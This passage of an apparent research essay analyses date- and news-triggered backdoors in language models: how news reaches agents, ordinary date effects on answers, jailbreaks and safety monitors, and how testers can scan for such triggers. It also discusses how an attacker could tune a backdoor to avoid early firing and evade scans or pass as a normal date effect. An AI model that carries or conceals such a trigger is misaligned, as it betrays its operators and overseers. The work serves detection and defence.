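Firing early is the more dangerous mistake for the attacker. If a backdoor in Claude Sonnet 4 had reacted whenever the model could not answer a question about an event, it would have fired on nearly half of the questions about 2023 and 2024, and testers would have noticed within hours. The attacker could reduce early firing by training the model to behave normally on obscure old events. The GPT-4 pilot suggests that a trigger based on dates in the text would be more precise, but it would be close to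 an absolute-date trigger and share its weakness to false dates.

A backdoor that wrongly stays silent is a smaller problem for the attacker, because a copy that rejects one report will receive others. Suppose an agent rejects 68 percent of genuine news as fabricated, as Claude Sonnet 5 did in the test above, and its backdoor is triggered only by news it accepts as real. After ten articles, the probability that it has accepted at least one is 1 − 0.68<sup>10</sup>, or about 98 percent, if the ten judgements are independent. But a model that treats its environment as a simulation will probably reject all ten, and other copies with the same system prompt may well do the same.

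A model that doubts a news event is real may still act harmfully. *Models may behave worse when eval aware* found that Gemini sometimes took undesired actions in tests even after its reasoning had identified the situation as contrived, and that this reasoning could make such actions more frequent. Gemini often treated the situation as a puzzle or as a simulation without consequences. The models tested had no planted backdoor, but a backdoored agent that took the news for part of a game might still delete real files.

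## How breaking news reaches AI agents

Software automatically adds the date to many conversations but rarely adds news. Apart from an occasional notice in a system prompt, an agent learns of an event only by reading about it in something like a search result, an email or a message from the user. How soon and how often that happens determines the share of copies that receive the trigger within a given time, which is *q* in the synchrony formula.

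### Searches that a model chooses to run

Most chat assistants can search the web, but don't search for every message. Searching is expensive and slows the reply, so automatic routing determines when to search, and the companies do not disclose how the routing works, according to Columbia Journalism Review.

In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied when chatbots search the web. They analysed 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users of four chatbots. They also took 1,000 opening messages from ChatGPT conversations and sent them to a recent model from each chatbot's company. ChatGPT had searched the web for exactly half of those messages.

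| Chatbot | User messages that led to a search, donated conversations | Model tested | Searched, out of 1,000 messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 6.1% | GPT-5.3 | 140 |
| Grok | 5.6% | Grok 4.3 | 766 |
| DeepSeek | 4.8% | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 584 |
| Claude | 2.6% | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 825 |

Searching became more common over the period the donated conversations cover, so current shares are probably higher than those in the second column. Claude searched least in real use but most in the test. The difference may come from what its users ask for, since programming sites dominate its search results and programming is among the topics that least often lead to a search.

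How often a model searches also depends on its harness. When Amani and colleagues gave OpenAI's o4-mini the search instructions written for GPT-5.3, it searched in response to 478 of the messages instead of 634. Giving GPT-5.3 the instructions written for o4-mini had a small effect, raising its count from 140 to 169. Two companies that run the same weights with different instructions can therefore differ in how often news reaches their agents.

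It is harder to measure how often a model fails to search when it should. Of the 500 messages for which ChatGPT had once searched, GPT-5.3 answered at least 360 without searching. But an automatic judge rated the factual accuracy of its answers at an average of 3.97 out of 5 without a search and 3.50 with one, so most of the messages it answered without searching probably didn't need current facts.

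Some chatbots get breaking news by searching the web. ChatGPT at first wrongly denied that US forces had captured Nicolás Maduro, but two days later it searched the web and answered correctly. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus reports in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* that Claude and Google's chatbot did not make this mistake on the first day. The missing search would have made no difference to a backdoor triggered by the capture, because the user's question already mentioned it. Skipping a search keeps an event out of the context only if the user doesn't mention it, as in "Who is the president of Venezuela?"

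An agent can also come across the news while searching for something else. ChatGPT received about 43 results for each message that led to a search, and Claude about 17. If one result in 200 mentioned a given event, the chance of at least one mention would be 19 percent for ChatGPT and 8 percent for Claude.

### Products that always search

Some products run a search before every answer, so any question triggers one. Perplexity, for example, promises answers based on live web content. But the search can still fail. After Perplexity gave a wrong answer about Maduro, the company said its system had flagged the question as likely fraud and therefore used less computation to answer it.

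In the UK, Google does not show AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, for searches about the latest news. It displays links to news articles instead, according to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), so the user reads the story without a model summarising it.

### From publication to search result

Major news becomes searchable within hours. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions about BBC stories, mostly within 24 hours of publication. Four got more than 90 percent right, and GPT-5 got 85 percent right. Of the 12,600 answers, 581 (4.6 percent) were wrong because the chatbot failed to find relevant pages.

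That figure understates how often search failed, because models without search still chose the right one of five options 51 to 61 percent of the time. The conditions were also favourable, since BBC stories are easy to find and the questions were directly about them. Accuracy was lowest in Hindi, at 79 percent, often because the search returned English pages with different details. An event that only local Hindi media covered would probably reach fewer agents.

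Scores on harder questions vary much more. In *LiveNewsBench* (Zhang, McKeown and Muresan, 2026), accuracy ranged from about 10 to 90 percent, depending on the model, the harness and the number of searches allowed. However, each question required details from several articles, while a single headline may be enough to trigger a backdoor.

Pages from unknown websites take longer to appear in search results. For *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (2026), researchers published pages on subjects that almost nobody had written about. Google indexed them within 48 hours, but the crawlers that collect pages for AI companies took ten days to find them. In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026), ByteDance's assistant Doubao cited newly published articles about invented concepts after one day, while ChatGPT and Baidu's Wenxin took three to five. An attacker who published a made-up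 news story on an obscure site could not count on many agents finding it the same day.

AI search tools can also be slow to drop a deleted story. Doubao still cited the invented articles on days 12 to 15, after the researchers had deleted them. *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* (2026) found that the median age of pages cited for the most time-sensitive questions was 18 days, so half of those pages were too old to mention an event from the past two weeks.

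### Documents, email, timers and users

Many companies connect an assistant to their own files. For each question, the software searches the files and adds the best-matching passages to the model's context. News of an event can reach the model this way only after an employee has written about it and the software has indexed the document, which may not happen until the next day if indexing runs overnight. A change in tax law would soon appear in an accounting firm's files, but a foreign minister's resignation might never appear there. Once a document mentions an event, the software can keep adding that passage to contexts for years.

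Email can reach an agent faster, because an incoming message can start the agent without anyone asking a question. In Matsuoka's example, agents automatically fetch a routine-looking email that contains the trigger. Some can only draft text, but they can still pass the trigger to agents with more powerful tools. News could spread the same way. For example, a coding agent without web access might receive a task description that another agent wrote after reading a newsletter.

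A timer starts agents that run scheduled tasks or follow a news feed. On average, an agent that checks the news every hour finds a story 30 minutes after publication, and one that checks once a day finds it after 12 hours. News reaches an agent this way only if somebody has set up the agent to follow it.

Users can bring an event into a model's context by mentioning it, even when the model runs on a laptop without an internet connection. This happens only after the user has heard the news and has a reason to mention it. Automated jobs, such as processing invoices or running software tests overnight, usually have no user to mention the news.

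In the Reuters Institute's survey, 10 percent of people used chatbots for news each week, up from 7 percent in 2025, though Press Gazette reports no rise in the UK or the US. One percent of people called chatbots their main news source. Of those who used chatbots for news, 35 percent used them to get the latest news and 42 percent to ask follow-up questions, which often mention the event.

### Most tasks involve no news

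In the donated conversations, about one ChatGPT message in 16 led to a search. Most searches concern topics other than news, and travel, weather and shopping lead to the most searches. Tech Digest, citing a working paper based on 1.5 million ChatGPT conversations, reports that people were looking for information in 24 percent of conversations in July 2025, up from 14 percent a year earlier. That category covers any information, so the share about current events must be smaller.

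Other figures for search use are higher. According to MediaPost, the marketing-data company Semrush estimated that the share of ChatGPT sessions that used search varied between 15 and 66.3 percent and fell every month from November 2025 to February 2026. Part of the gap may be because a session can contain many messages.

Many copies of a model could encounter a major story on the day it breaks, even if most copies are doing something else. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026) reports that OpenAI put ChatGPT's search volume at a fifth of Google's in November 2026, counting only requests that led to a web search. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* (2026) notes that the company has not explained how it compared the two.

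### One resignation and 1,000 agents

Suppose that a head of government resigns on a Monday at 10 a.m. and that reports appear online at once. The resignation is the trigger for a backdoor in 1,000 agents that run on the same weights. If an agent reads *n* texts and a share *m* of all such texts report the resignation, the probability that it has received the trigger is

$$
P(\text{reached}) = 1 - (1 - m)^n
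$$

The table applies this formula to three kinds of agents. A fourth kind prepares a news briefing once every 24 hours and always includes the resignation. These agents' briefing times are spread evenly over the day. The numbers in the second and third columns are invented.

| Agents | Number | Texts read and share reporting the event | Reached in 1 hour | 1 day | 1 week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
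| News briefings | 100 | One briefing a day, 100% | 4 | 100 | 100 |
| Email assistants | 200 | 5 emails an hour, 40 per working day, 1% | 10 | 66 | 173 |
| Chat assistants | 300 | 4 conversations per working day, 1% | 2 | 12 | 55 |
| Coding agents | 400 | 10 tasks per working day, 0.1% | 0 | 4 | 20 |
| Share of all 1,000 | | | 2% | 18% | 35% |

By the end of the week, 18 percent of the chat assistants have received the news. This is plausible given that 10 percent of people use chatbots for news each week, since others may mention a resignation in passing. The total of 35 percent is well below the 60 percent assumed in the earlier comparison of a headline with a date. It includes every agent that received the report, even if its model would not recognise it.

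The result depends heavily on the mix of agents. If the 100 briefing agents were coding agents instead, the share after one day would drop from 18 to 8 percent. A one-hour delay before the first report would reduce the first column to zero and barely change the other two.

The formula also assumes that each text has an independent chance of containing the news, which overestimates how likely the email assistants are to receive it. Some are used at companies where nobody writes about politics and may not receive the news for a week or even a month. Others handle inboxes that get several newsletters and would receive it within the hour.

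### The same report in many contexts

Many agents may read identical sentences about an event, even on different websites, because newspapers around the world print text from a few news agencies, such as Reuters and the Associated Press. The news stories selected for *LLMLagBench* had appeared in an average of ten outlets each.

Search can further narrow the range of sources that agents read. In the donated conversations, ten websites supplied 21 percent of ChatGPT's search results and 32 percent of Grok's. In Zhang and colleagues' test harness, every model searched through the same supplier, Tavily, and received the titles and short extracts of the top ten pages for each query. Two models from rival companies that sent the same query at the same time in such a harness would read the same headlines.

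The major chatbots draw on different parts of the web. Reddit and YouTube dominated the results on ChatGPT and Grok but never appeared in Claude's. Suzgun and colleagues found that Grok cited the BBC in 28.5 percent of its answers. Claude never cited it but still answered 90.4 percent of the questions about BBC stories correctly, because it found the facts on other pages. Publishers' restrictions on AI crawlers probably explain part of the difference in sources.

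A backdoor that had learned particular phrases from news reports, rather than the event itself, would fire more reliably if thousands of agents read the same news agency sentence than if each read a different paraphrase. One that responded to the meaning would still fire if the agents read different sources.

Websites' reliance on a few news agencies is also a risk for the attacker. If an agency wrongly reported that the person named in a trigger had taken office, the report could appear on hundreds of websites before the agency corrected it. Copies of the backdoored model that read the report would then act as if the event had happened, giving their owners a chance to find the backdoor before the real event.

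## The winter-break hypothesis and other date effects without a backdoor

A model can react to the date even if nobody trained it to. In December 2023 many people suspected that OpenAI's GPT-4 had become lazy because its prompt gave a December date. The evidence for that was poor, but later experiments found that changing only the date in a prompt changes some of a model's answers. Anyone looking for a planted date trigger has to tell it apart from these ordinary effects.

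### A lazy model in December

The complaints began after November 6, 2023, when OpenAI introduced GPT-4 Turbo. Users reported that the chatbot gave short answers, left parts of a program for them to complete, or explained how to do a task instead of doing it. On the day after Thanksgiving, it told one user to fill in the remaining data himself.

On December 8 the ChatGPT account on X acknowledged the complaints. OpenAI (2023) wrote that it had not updated the model since November 11 and that the laziness "certainly isn't intentional". This raised the question of how an unchanged model could behave differently. One reply suggested that a model that imitates people and receives the date might be less useful in winter. Another user, Mike Swoopskee, guessed that the model had learned from its training text that people slow down in December and put off bigger projects until the new year.

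The guess was reasonable, because the date line is one of the few parts of the input that change every day while the weights stay the same, and language models do pick up habits from the people who wrote their training text. OpenAI offered a more ordinary explanation. According to Search Engine Roundtable, the company added that the model had not changed itself, and that differences in behaviour can be subtle and affect only some prompts. A weakness could therefore have been there since November 11 without many people noticing it at first.

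The timing also counts against the hypothesis, because a December date cannot explain complaints from November. In July 2023, researchers from Stanford and Berkeley had already reported that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were getting significantly worse at some tasks, according to CIO Dive.

### Lynch's test and the failed replications

The developer Rob Lynch tested the idea on December 11. According to his post, which Willison (2023) reproduces, he sent GPT-4 Turbo the same request 954 times through the API, asking for code that performs a machine-learning task without ready-made libraries. The system prompt gave the month as May in half of the runs and December in the other half.

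The answers averaged 4,298 characters for May and 4,086 for December, a drop of 4.9 percent. A t-test, a standard method for comparing two averages, gave a p-value below 2.28 × 10<sup>−7</sup>, meaning that a gap this large would occur by chance less than once in four million tests if the month made no difference. Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?* reported that the model's answers are 5 percent shorter when it is told that it's December, though Lynch had tried only one request.

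Ian Arawjo, a postdoctoral fellow at Harvard, could not reproduce the result. His December 12 post, reprinted in Science Times (2023), gives a sample size of 240. He also objected that the answer lengths do not follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), so a t-test is the wrong tool. He then ran a test suited to such data and again found no difference, as van der Watt reported in *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?* (2023).

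The objection that the data don't follow a bell curve is weaker than it sounds. A t-test compares averages, and the average of 477 values is approximately normally distributed even when the individual values aren't, unless a few are extreme. A lopsided distribution alone would not produce a p-value of one in four million.

Sample size explains only some of the disagreement. Lynch's figures imply how much the length varied from one answer to the next. If *s* is the standard deviation of the lengths, then

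$$
t = \frac{4298 - 4086}{s\sqrt{2/477}} \approx 5.2
\quad\Rightarrow\quad
s \approx 630 \text{ characters}
$$

With that value, one can calculate how often a smaller experiment would detect a difference of 212 characters if it were real, using the usual threshold of *p* < 0.05:

| Answers per month | Chance of detecting the difference |
|---|---|
| 80 | 56% |
| 120 | 74% |
| 240 | 96% |
| 477 | Over 99% |

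Ximalaya Technology Team's *Why Is ChatGPT Getting Lazier?* describes a replication with 80 answers per month that gave a p-value of about 0.089. Little can be concluded from this, because an experiment of that size would miss a real difference almost half the time. Arawjo's result is much stronger evidence if he collected 240 answers for each month, but considerably weaker if 240 was the total. Larger samples were expensive for hobbyists, since one run of Lynch's test cost about $28.

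Both men may also have measured correctly despite getting different results. Arawjo's request or system prompts may have differed from Lynch's in some detail that mattered. The service may also have changed between the two experiments or during one of them. If Lynch collected all his May answers before his December ones, a change on OpenAI's servers in between would look like an effect of the month.

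A fixed model's performance does seem to vary with the time of day and the day of the week. For *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, Tschisgale and Wulff (2026) gave one fixed version of GPT-4o the same physics problem ten times every three hours for almost three months. Across the 6,930 answers, the average score did not drift, but daily and weekly rhythms explained about 20 percent of the variation and could move the score by up to 14 percent of the full scale. A prompt line that gives only the date cannot cause changes within a day, because it stays the same all day. Tschisgale and Wulff suggest server load as a cause, since a provider under pressure might switch to a way of running the model that uses less compute. They tested one problem on one model, and the peaks in their data match the predicted rhythms only roughly.

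### OpenAI's fix

In January 2024 OpenAI released gpt-4-0125-preview, a new version of GPT-4, to reduce cases of "laziness". The company said it completed tasks such as writing code more thoroughly. In early February OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that GPT-4 had been slow to improve in the new year but wrote that it should now be "much less lazy" (Fortune, 2024).

Swoopskee's version of the hypothesis depends on people postponing work until the new year. If the date had caused the problem, it should have gone away on January 1 without a new model, even though January is also winter. The simplest explanation is that GPT-4 Turbo, or the version of it in ChatGPT, was worse at finishing long tasks from the start. The date may also have made a small difference for some prompts.

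### The same question on another day

Two research teams have since tested the effect of dates much more carefully, on models they ran themselves. Both kept everything but the date constant, so repeated runs with the same date gave identical text.

*The Date You Didn't Set* tested the six open models whose date lines appear in the table of chat templates above. Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh gave each model 96 questions from each of four benchmarks covering factual knowledge, school mathematics, following instructions and writing code. They repeated every question with nine dates between 2024 and 2026 and counted how often an answer switched between right and wrong from one date to another.

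Changing the date switched a median of 6.6 percent of answers between right and wrong across combinations of model and benchmark, and the highest figure was 23.7 percent. Moving the date just one day later switched 4.3 percent. The average score changed by a median of only 2.3 percentage points, because about as many answers went from wrong to right as from right to wrong. On the programming problems, a fifth of SmolLM3's answers switched, but its score changed by only 3.5 points.

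The researchers also kept the date fixed and changed the batch size, which is the number of requests a machine processes together. In theory, batch size should not affect the answers, but it changes how the machine rounds its calculations. Changing it switched 4.2 percent of the answers, about as many as changing the date by one day.

| Model | Answer text differs, two dates | Switches, two dates | Switches, next day | Switches, batch size |
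|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68% | 8.0% | 4.2% | 5.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68% | 6.3% | 3.6% | 4.7% |
| SmolLM3 3B | 68% | 15.9% | 16.0% | 16.4% |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 69% | 5.9% | 6.1% | 4.9% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 38% | 2.7% | 2.7% | 2.9% |
| gpt-oss 20B | 81% | 9.5% | 8.9% | 8.6% |

The wording of an answer changes far more often than its correctness, as the first column shows. Some changes have no obvious connection to the date. Llama 3.2 had to find the zeros of *x*² + 1 in a number system that contains only 0 and 1, where 1 + 1 equals 0. With the date February 10, 2025, it calculated 1 + 1 = 2 and concluded that there were no zeros. With February 12, it got the sum right and gave the correct answer, *x* = 1.

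Such changes probably come from questions on which the model is nearly undecided, where any small difference in the context can change its answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found evidence for this by testing nine models on every date of 2024. On a broad knowledge test, Llama 3.1 8B gave its chosen answer an average probability of 84 percent on questions where the answer never changed with the date, but only 42 percent on questions where it did. Longer answers are more sensitive to the date. The gap between the best and worst dates averaged 2.5 percentage points for multiple-choice questions and 7.8 for mathematics problems that a model solves step by step, because one changed word early on can alter the rest of the solution.

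These gaps are larger than the differences between ordinary days, because they compare the two most extreme dates of a whole year. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also conclude that the date matters more than batch size, but they compared the two on only one model and one benchmark. The model's accuracy varied by 0.78 percent of its average across dates and 0.61 percent across batch sizes, a small difference. Across six wordings of the system prompt, it also varied by 0.78 percent. The date seems to act like any other small edit to the prompt, except that the software makes this edit every midnight.

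Hosted models are affected too. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues ran GPT-5.1 on each day from December 3 to 9, 2025, and its score on a set of hard science questions varied by up to 4 percent. They ran every test twice a day and got identical scores both times, so random variation cannot explain the differences between days. A change on OpenAI's servers could still explain them, because the researchers had to wait for the real date to advance.

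### Winter in the Llama models

Zahran and colleagues measured how far each of the 1,096 dates from 2024 to 2026 moved a model's probabilities for its next tokens, compared with a fixed date. For the two Llama models, the fixed date was July 14, 2026, and the month mattered most, explaining 41 to 63 percent of the variation. January dates moved the output of Llama 3.2 five times as much as the median date did, and December dates about twice as much. July dates moved it least. This pattern resembles a winter break, but the changes were measured from a date in July.

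But the measure is a distance from July, and a distant output can be better, worse or just different. The result may arise because January is about as far from July as a month can be. It may also arise because December and January are next to the training cutoff of December 2023 in the Llama template. Zahran and colleagues could not separate the two explanations without repeating the measurement from a starting date in another season.

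There is a slight hint that some dates lead to worse answers. On two of the four benchmarks, the dates that affected Llama 3.2 the most, nearly all in mid-December and mid-January, lowered its score by a few points on average, while random dates lowered it less. The largest single drop was 6.2 points, for December 15, 2024. None of the drops was statistically significant. For Mistral and gpt-oss, the year mattered more than the month, and no part of the date had a clear effect on SmolLM3. A habit learned from human writing about the holidays should appear in more than one family of models, since they all learn from much the same web text.

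Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues looked for a pattern across the year and found none. The median correlation between a model's accuracy and how late in 2024 the date fell was 0.02. A dip limited to December would barely change that figure, but it would lower different models' scores on the same days, and the models had no bad days in common. The scores of two models moved in the same direction on 51 percent of dates, about what chance would produce.

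These experiments measured whether answers were correct, and Lynch measured how long they were, so they can't rule out that GPT-4 Turbo wrote shorter code in December. But they undermine the conclusion that his result shows a seasonal habit. When almost any change of date alters many answers, a difference between May and December is no surprise, and March and September might have differed just as much. Evidence of a winter break would have to show that, across many requests, answers get shorter every December and return to their usual length in between.

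### Judges, jailbreaks and safety monitors

Date effects also reach the tests used to decide whether a model is safe. Zahran and colleagues first tested whether a reader would notice the changes in wording. They gave GPT-5.4 pairs of answers that a model had written to the same instruction under two plausible dates, without showing it which date went with which answer. When the answers differed, GPT-5.4 preferred one in 61 to 73 percent of cases, depending on the model, so most of the changes were more than cosmetic. It did not consistently favor either date.

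They then took 786 jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to comply with a harmful request, all of which had worked on Llama 3.2 when the prompt gave the date as April 26, 2026. When rerun with that date, all 786 worked again and produced exactly the same responses. With each of eight other plausible dates, between 68 and 85 percent still worked. More than half failed on at least one date, but only 2.5 percent failed on all eight.

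The researchers started with jailbreaks that had worked on April 26, so any change could only lower the number that worked. Some prompts that failed on April 26 would presumably work on another day, so the result doesn't show that the model was easier to jailbreak on that date. If a developer tests a new safeguard on a collection of old jailbreaks, and the date in the prompt has changed since they were collected, up to a third may fail even without the safeguard. Changing the batch size can also make stored jailbreaks fail, as 9 of 32 did in a pilot run that processed four prompts at a time instead of one.

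The dates had less effect on ordinary refusals. No plausible date significantly changed how often any of the six models refused harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process.

Last, Zahran and colleagues tested monitors, small classifiers that read a model's internal signals and flag harmful prompts. They trained the monitors on prompts dated April 26, 2026, and set them to flag 1 percent of harmless ones. With dates in mid-December 2024 or mid-January, the simpler type of monitor missed 3.7 to 4.4 percent of harmful prompts, up from 2.4 percent. It also raised fewer false alarms, so the date had in effect made it less sensitive. The monitors still caught nearly all jailbreaks on every date. These averages cover only the deeper half of the network. The researchers chose that half after seeing where the effects were largest, so the true effect may be smaller.

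A company that calibrates a monitor in spring and doesn't recalibrate it could therefore have slightly weaker protection in January. This would help someone who planted a backdoor for January 1, even if they hadn't planned on it, though a rise of one or two percentage points is a small advantage.

### Effects that every copy shares

Changing the batch size alters about as many answers as changing the date, but the errors from batch size are scattered over different copies at different times, because the number of requests on a machine changes from moment to moment. The date line is the same for every copy in the same product and time zone. If a date makes a model slightly more likely to give a particular wrong answer about a drug dose, every copy asked that question that day has the same bias.

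This is a weak form of the synchrony that a date trigger would produce, and it arises without anyone planting it. It does little harm overall, because each date also changes other answers from wrong to right. The good and bad dates also differed between the models that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested. A hospital that checks one model's answers against a different model's would therefore have some protection against these errors, but it might have none against a backdoor that both models had learned from the same contaminated text.

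Implausible dates can have much larger effects. Zahran and colleagues searched about 3.7 million possible dates for the ones that disrupted each model most. On a subset of the knowledge test, Llama 3.1 scored 36.5 points lower when the prompt gave the date as January 17, 3846, mostly because it refused to answer and questioned the date. Its score rose by a point with July 14 of the same year. Llama 3.2 lost about 20 points with some dates in 1941 and 1963. The other four models had no significant losses.

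A tester who didn't know the history of Llama 3.1 might well report a backdoor after seeing its reaction to January 17, 3846. The model's behaviour is normal on nearly all dates and changes sharply on one, as it would with an absolute-date trigger. Nothing suggests that anyone at Meta planted this behaviour, so a strong reaction to one date is not enough to show that somebody trained it in deliberately.

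### Planted triggers among ordinary changes

Ordinary date effects also make some planted triggers harder to detect. Suppose a tester gives a model 1,000 questions with the date December 31, 2030, and the same questions with the date January 1, 2031. At the median rate for consecutive days, about 43 answers will switch between right and wrong even without a backdoor. If each is equally likely to switch in either direction, the number of correct answers will typically change by about √43, or between six and seven.

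A backdoor that spoiled 50 of the 1,000 answers from January 1 would stand out clearly, but one that spoiled ten would be within ordinary variation, and the tester would need several thousand questions to detect it with reasonable confidence. Comparing the texts directly would not help, because the wording of most answers changes from day to day even without a backdoor.

Noise from ordinary date effects matters much less when the hidden behaviour is something the model would never otherwise do. In *SilentCall*, the models without a backdoor made none of the hidden calls in 1,000 requests dated 2026, so even a handful of such calls would be suspicious. An attacker who wanted a backdoor to pass for an ordinary date effect would do better to make the model's code or advice slightly worse than to have it delete files.

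A hosted model may behave differently on different dates because the provider has changed the model or its configuration. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) describes a study that asked chatbots the same questions every day and also asked the Claude models for their training cutoff. Claude Sonnet 5 usually answered January 2026, but on six days in September it answered the end of August 2026. On those days its comments were also 16 percent longer and its judgements harsher, which suggests that Anthropic was serving a different model or configuration under the same name.

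A user who saw only the longer comments might have blamed the date, as people did with GPT-4 in 2023. When a hosted model starts behaving differently on a certain day, outsiders usually can't tell whether the cause is the date line, an unannounced update, a busy server or a planted trigger. Someone who has the weights can rule out the update and the server by running the same model with both dates on the same machine.

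## Testing a model for a date trigger before the date arrives

A model has no internal clock, so a backdoor triggered by a date in 2031 should fire today if the prompt gives that date. The tester writes the future date where the software normally puts today's, gives the model an ordinary task and watches what it does.

### Ten years in 11,000 calls

The ten years from January 1, 2027 to December 31, 2036 contain 3,653 days. Three prompts for each day make 10,959 calls to the model. If *p* is the probability that the backdoor fires on a prompt with the right date, and *n* is the number of prompts per date, the probability of missing it is

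$$
P(\text{missed}) = (1-p)^n
$$

A backdoor that fires 90 percent of the time escapes all three prompts with probability 0.1<sup>3</sup>, or 0.001. A less reliable backdoor takes more work to find with the same confidence:

| Fires on the trigger date | Prompts per date | Calls for ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3 | 10,959 |
| 55% | 9 | 32,877 |
| 10% | 66 | 241,098 |
| 1% | 688 | 2,513,264 |

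The 55 percent is the low end of the range that fits the Morgin result.

Only a trigger that fires on a single day needs the full scan. If the backdoor fires on every date from January 1, 2031 onwards, three prompts dated December 31, 2036 will probably reveal it. If it fires throughout one year, as the Armada models did in 2026, testing one date per year is enough, for a total of 30 calls. It makes sense to run these tests before scanning single days.

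The tester also has to notice when the backdoor fires. Comparing the wording of answers helps little because most answers change with the date anyway, but actions are easier to check. For *SilentCall*, Pallakonda and colleagues built a two-stage monitor. A small classifier screens every tool call, then a language model reads the conversation around the most suspicious ones and checks whether the user's request justified them. The monitor caught every hidden upload and wrongly flagged 1.73 percent of legitimate calls. If each of the 10,959 test runs contained one tool call, the monitor would raise about 190 false alarms, few enough for one person to read, compared with about 1,800 for the classifier alone.

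All the malicious calls in that evaluation were the same upload command, so the monitor might do worse on other malicious calls. It would also miss a backdoor that makes the model give bad advice without calling a tool. To catch that kind of backdoor, the tester could look at the model's internal signals. Matsuoka describes probes, simple classifiers trained on those signals, that recognised when test models were about to switch to their hidden behaviour. They scored above 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and some were trained without any example of the trigger. He warns that a backdoor trained to evade a known probe might not show the same signal.

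Testing an agent requires changing more than the date in the prompt, because new files and log entries would still show the real date. The tester can set the clock of the whole test machine forward so that these carry the false date too. The machine should then stay offline, because a web search would reveal the real date.

### A second condition, a rare task and another date format

The 0.001 figure applies only if any ordinary prompt with the right date can set off the backdoor. A backdoor could also require the user to work for a government department, and triggers with two conditions are not hard to make. Qin, Hua and colleagues trained a model to give a fixed reply when a prompt involved both fruit and snow sports, and it did so on 96 percent of such prompts and 1 percent of harmless ones.

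A backdoor may fire 90 percent of the time when the date is right and the prompt meets a second condition. If one test prompt in 1,000 meets that condition, the backdoor fires on 0.09 percent of prompts with the right date, and a test with three prompts per date would miss it 99.7 percent of the time. Reducing the chance of a miss to 0.1 percent would take 7,672 prompts per date, or about 28 million calls in total.

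An operator can do much better by testing the model on the work it will do. A bank can use its own customers' questions, and if the second condition never arises at the bank, the backdoor can't activate there. Rare and dangerous tasks, such as restoring a company's files from a backup once a year, are harder to cover. A random sample from a normal week would probably not include such tasks, so the tester has to add them by hand and give the agent the tools it would have in real use.

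Testing different date formats also multiplies the number of calls. The chat templates and harnesses described earlier write a date in at least five ways, including "01 Jan 2031", "January 1, 2031" and "2031-01-01". Trying five formats takes 54,795 calls, before counting other languages. An operator can limit its tests to the format its own software uses, but a website that checks models for anyone who might download them has to try them all.

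### Dates close to the trigger

A tester could skip most dates if a backdoor also fired on dates near the one its author chose. Running three prompts with one date from each month would then cover ten years in 360 calls.

The Morgin adapter does not support this, since it never fired on the neighbouring dates its author tried. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) reports a very different result. Lelle trained an adapter for Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a small open model, to recognise malicious prompts, with a backdoor that made it let them through if they cited one particular RFC (a numbered document that defines an internet standard). The adapter let through 96 percent of malicious prompts that cited any RFC at all, but only 17 percent of those that cited similar documents from other bodies, such as ISO standards.

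If dates worked the same way, a backdoor meant for January 1, 2031 might respond to any date in 2031. But it is hard to predict which part of a trigger a model will learn to respond to. When Lelle gave Llama 3.2 1B the same backdoor, the model responded to any opening phrase that began with "per", the first word of the citation. With a different trigger phrase, the Qwen model still responded after small changes to the wording, but not to any other category of phrase that Lelle tried.

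Other experiments also found that inputs other than the exact trigger can activate a backdoor. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026), words other than the planted trigger produced harmful answers, and the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) tested random pieces of a five-token trigger. One token was enough to activate the backdoor in Google's 270-million-parameter Gemma 3 about half the time, while Microsoft's Phi-4-mini responded much less to fragments. They saw no clear pattern by model size.

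The difference between Lelle and Morgin is most likely due to what the models saw in training. Lelle added the triggered examples to a set of ordinary prompts, with no examples teaching the model that other RFCs were harmless. An attacker who plants a date trigger can also train the model to behave normally on neighbouring dates, and Bullwinkel and colleagues expect a careful attacker to do something similar. They also cite a 2024 study in which training against a backdoor made it harder to detect.

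A date scan should therefore start with the 360 calls, because they are cheap and will expose a carelessly made backdoor. If they trigger nothing, that is little evidence about the other 3,533 of the 3,653 days, which remain untested.

### News that has not happened

To test for a trigger that is a named event, the tester has to choose possible events and write news reports of them. Some events are predictable enough to list. If each of the United Nations' 193 member states has 20 plausible next leaders, a program can fill in 3,860 reports of a new leader taking office, about as many as there are days in ten years. But the trigger might be a merger, and the 500 largest companies can form 124,750 pairs. Testing each pair with three prompts would take more than 374,000 calls to the model, and mergers are only one kind of event.

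A tester in 2026 can reproduce the exact date line that software will write in 2031, but not the wording of a news report from that year. In Zhang and Stadie's test, models also labelled nearly all invented news as fabricated, so a backdoor that fires only on news the model accepts as real might stay inactive when tested with invented news and then fire on the real report.

Inputs that only resemble the trigger are more promising for finding news triggers than date triggers. The simplest of Qin and colleagues' models responded to fruit in general, not just to one phrase, and did so on 91 percent of prompts involving fruit. A backdoor triggered by one politician taking office might likewise respond to some reports about other politicians, unless the model was trained not to respond to them. Testers could give the model a few hundred invented news reports of different kinds and check whether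 any has an unusual effect.

### Backdoors that fire too early

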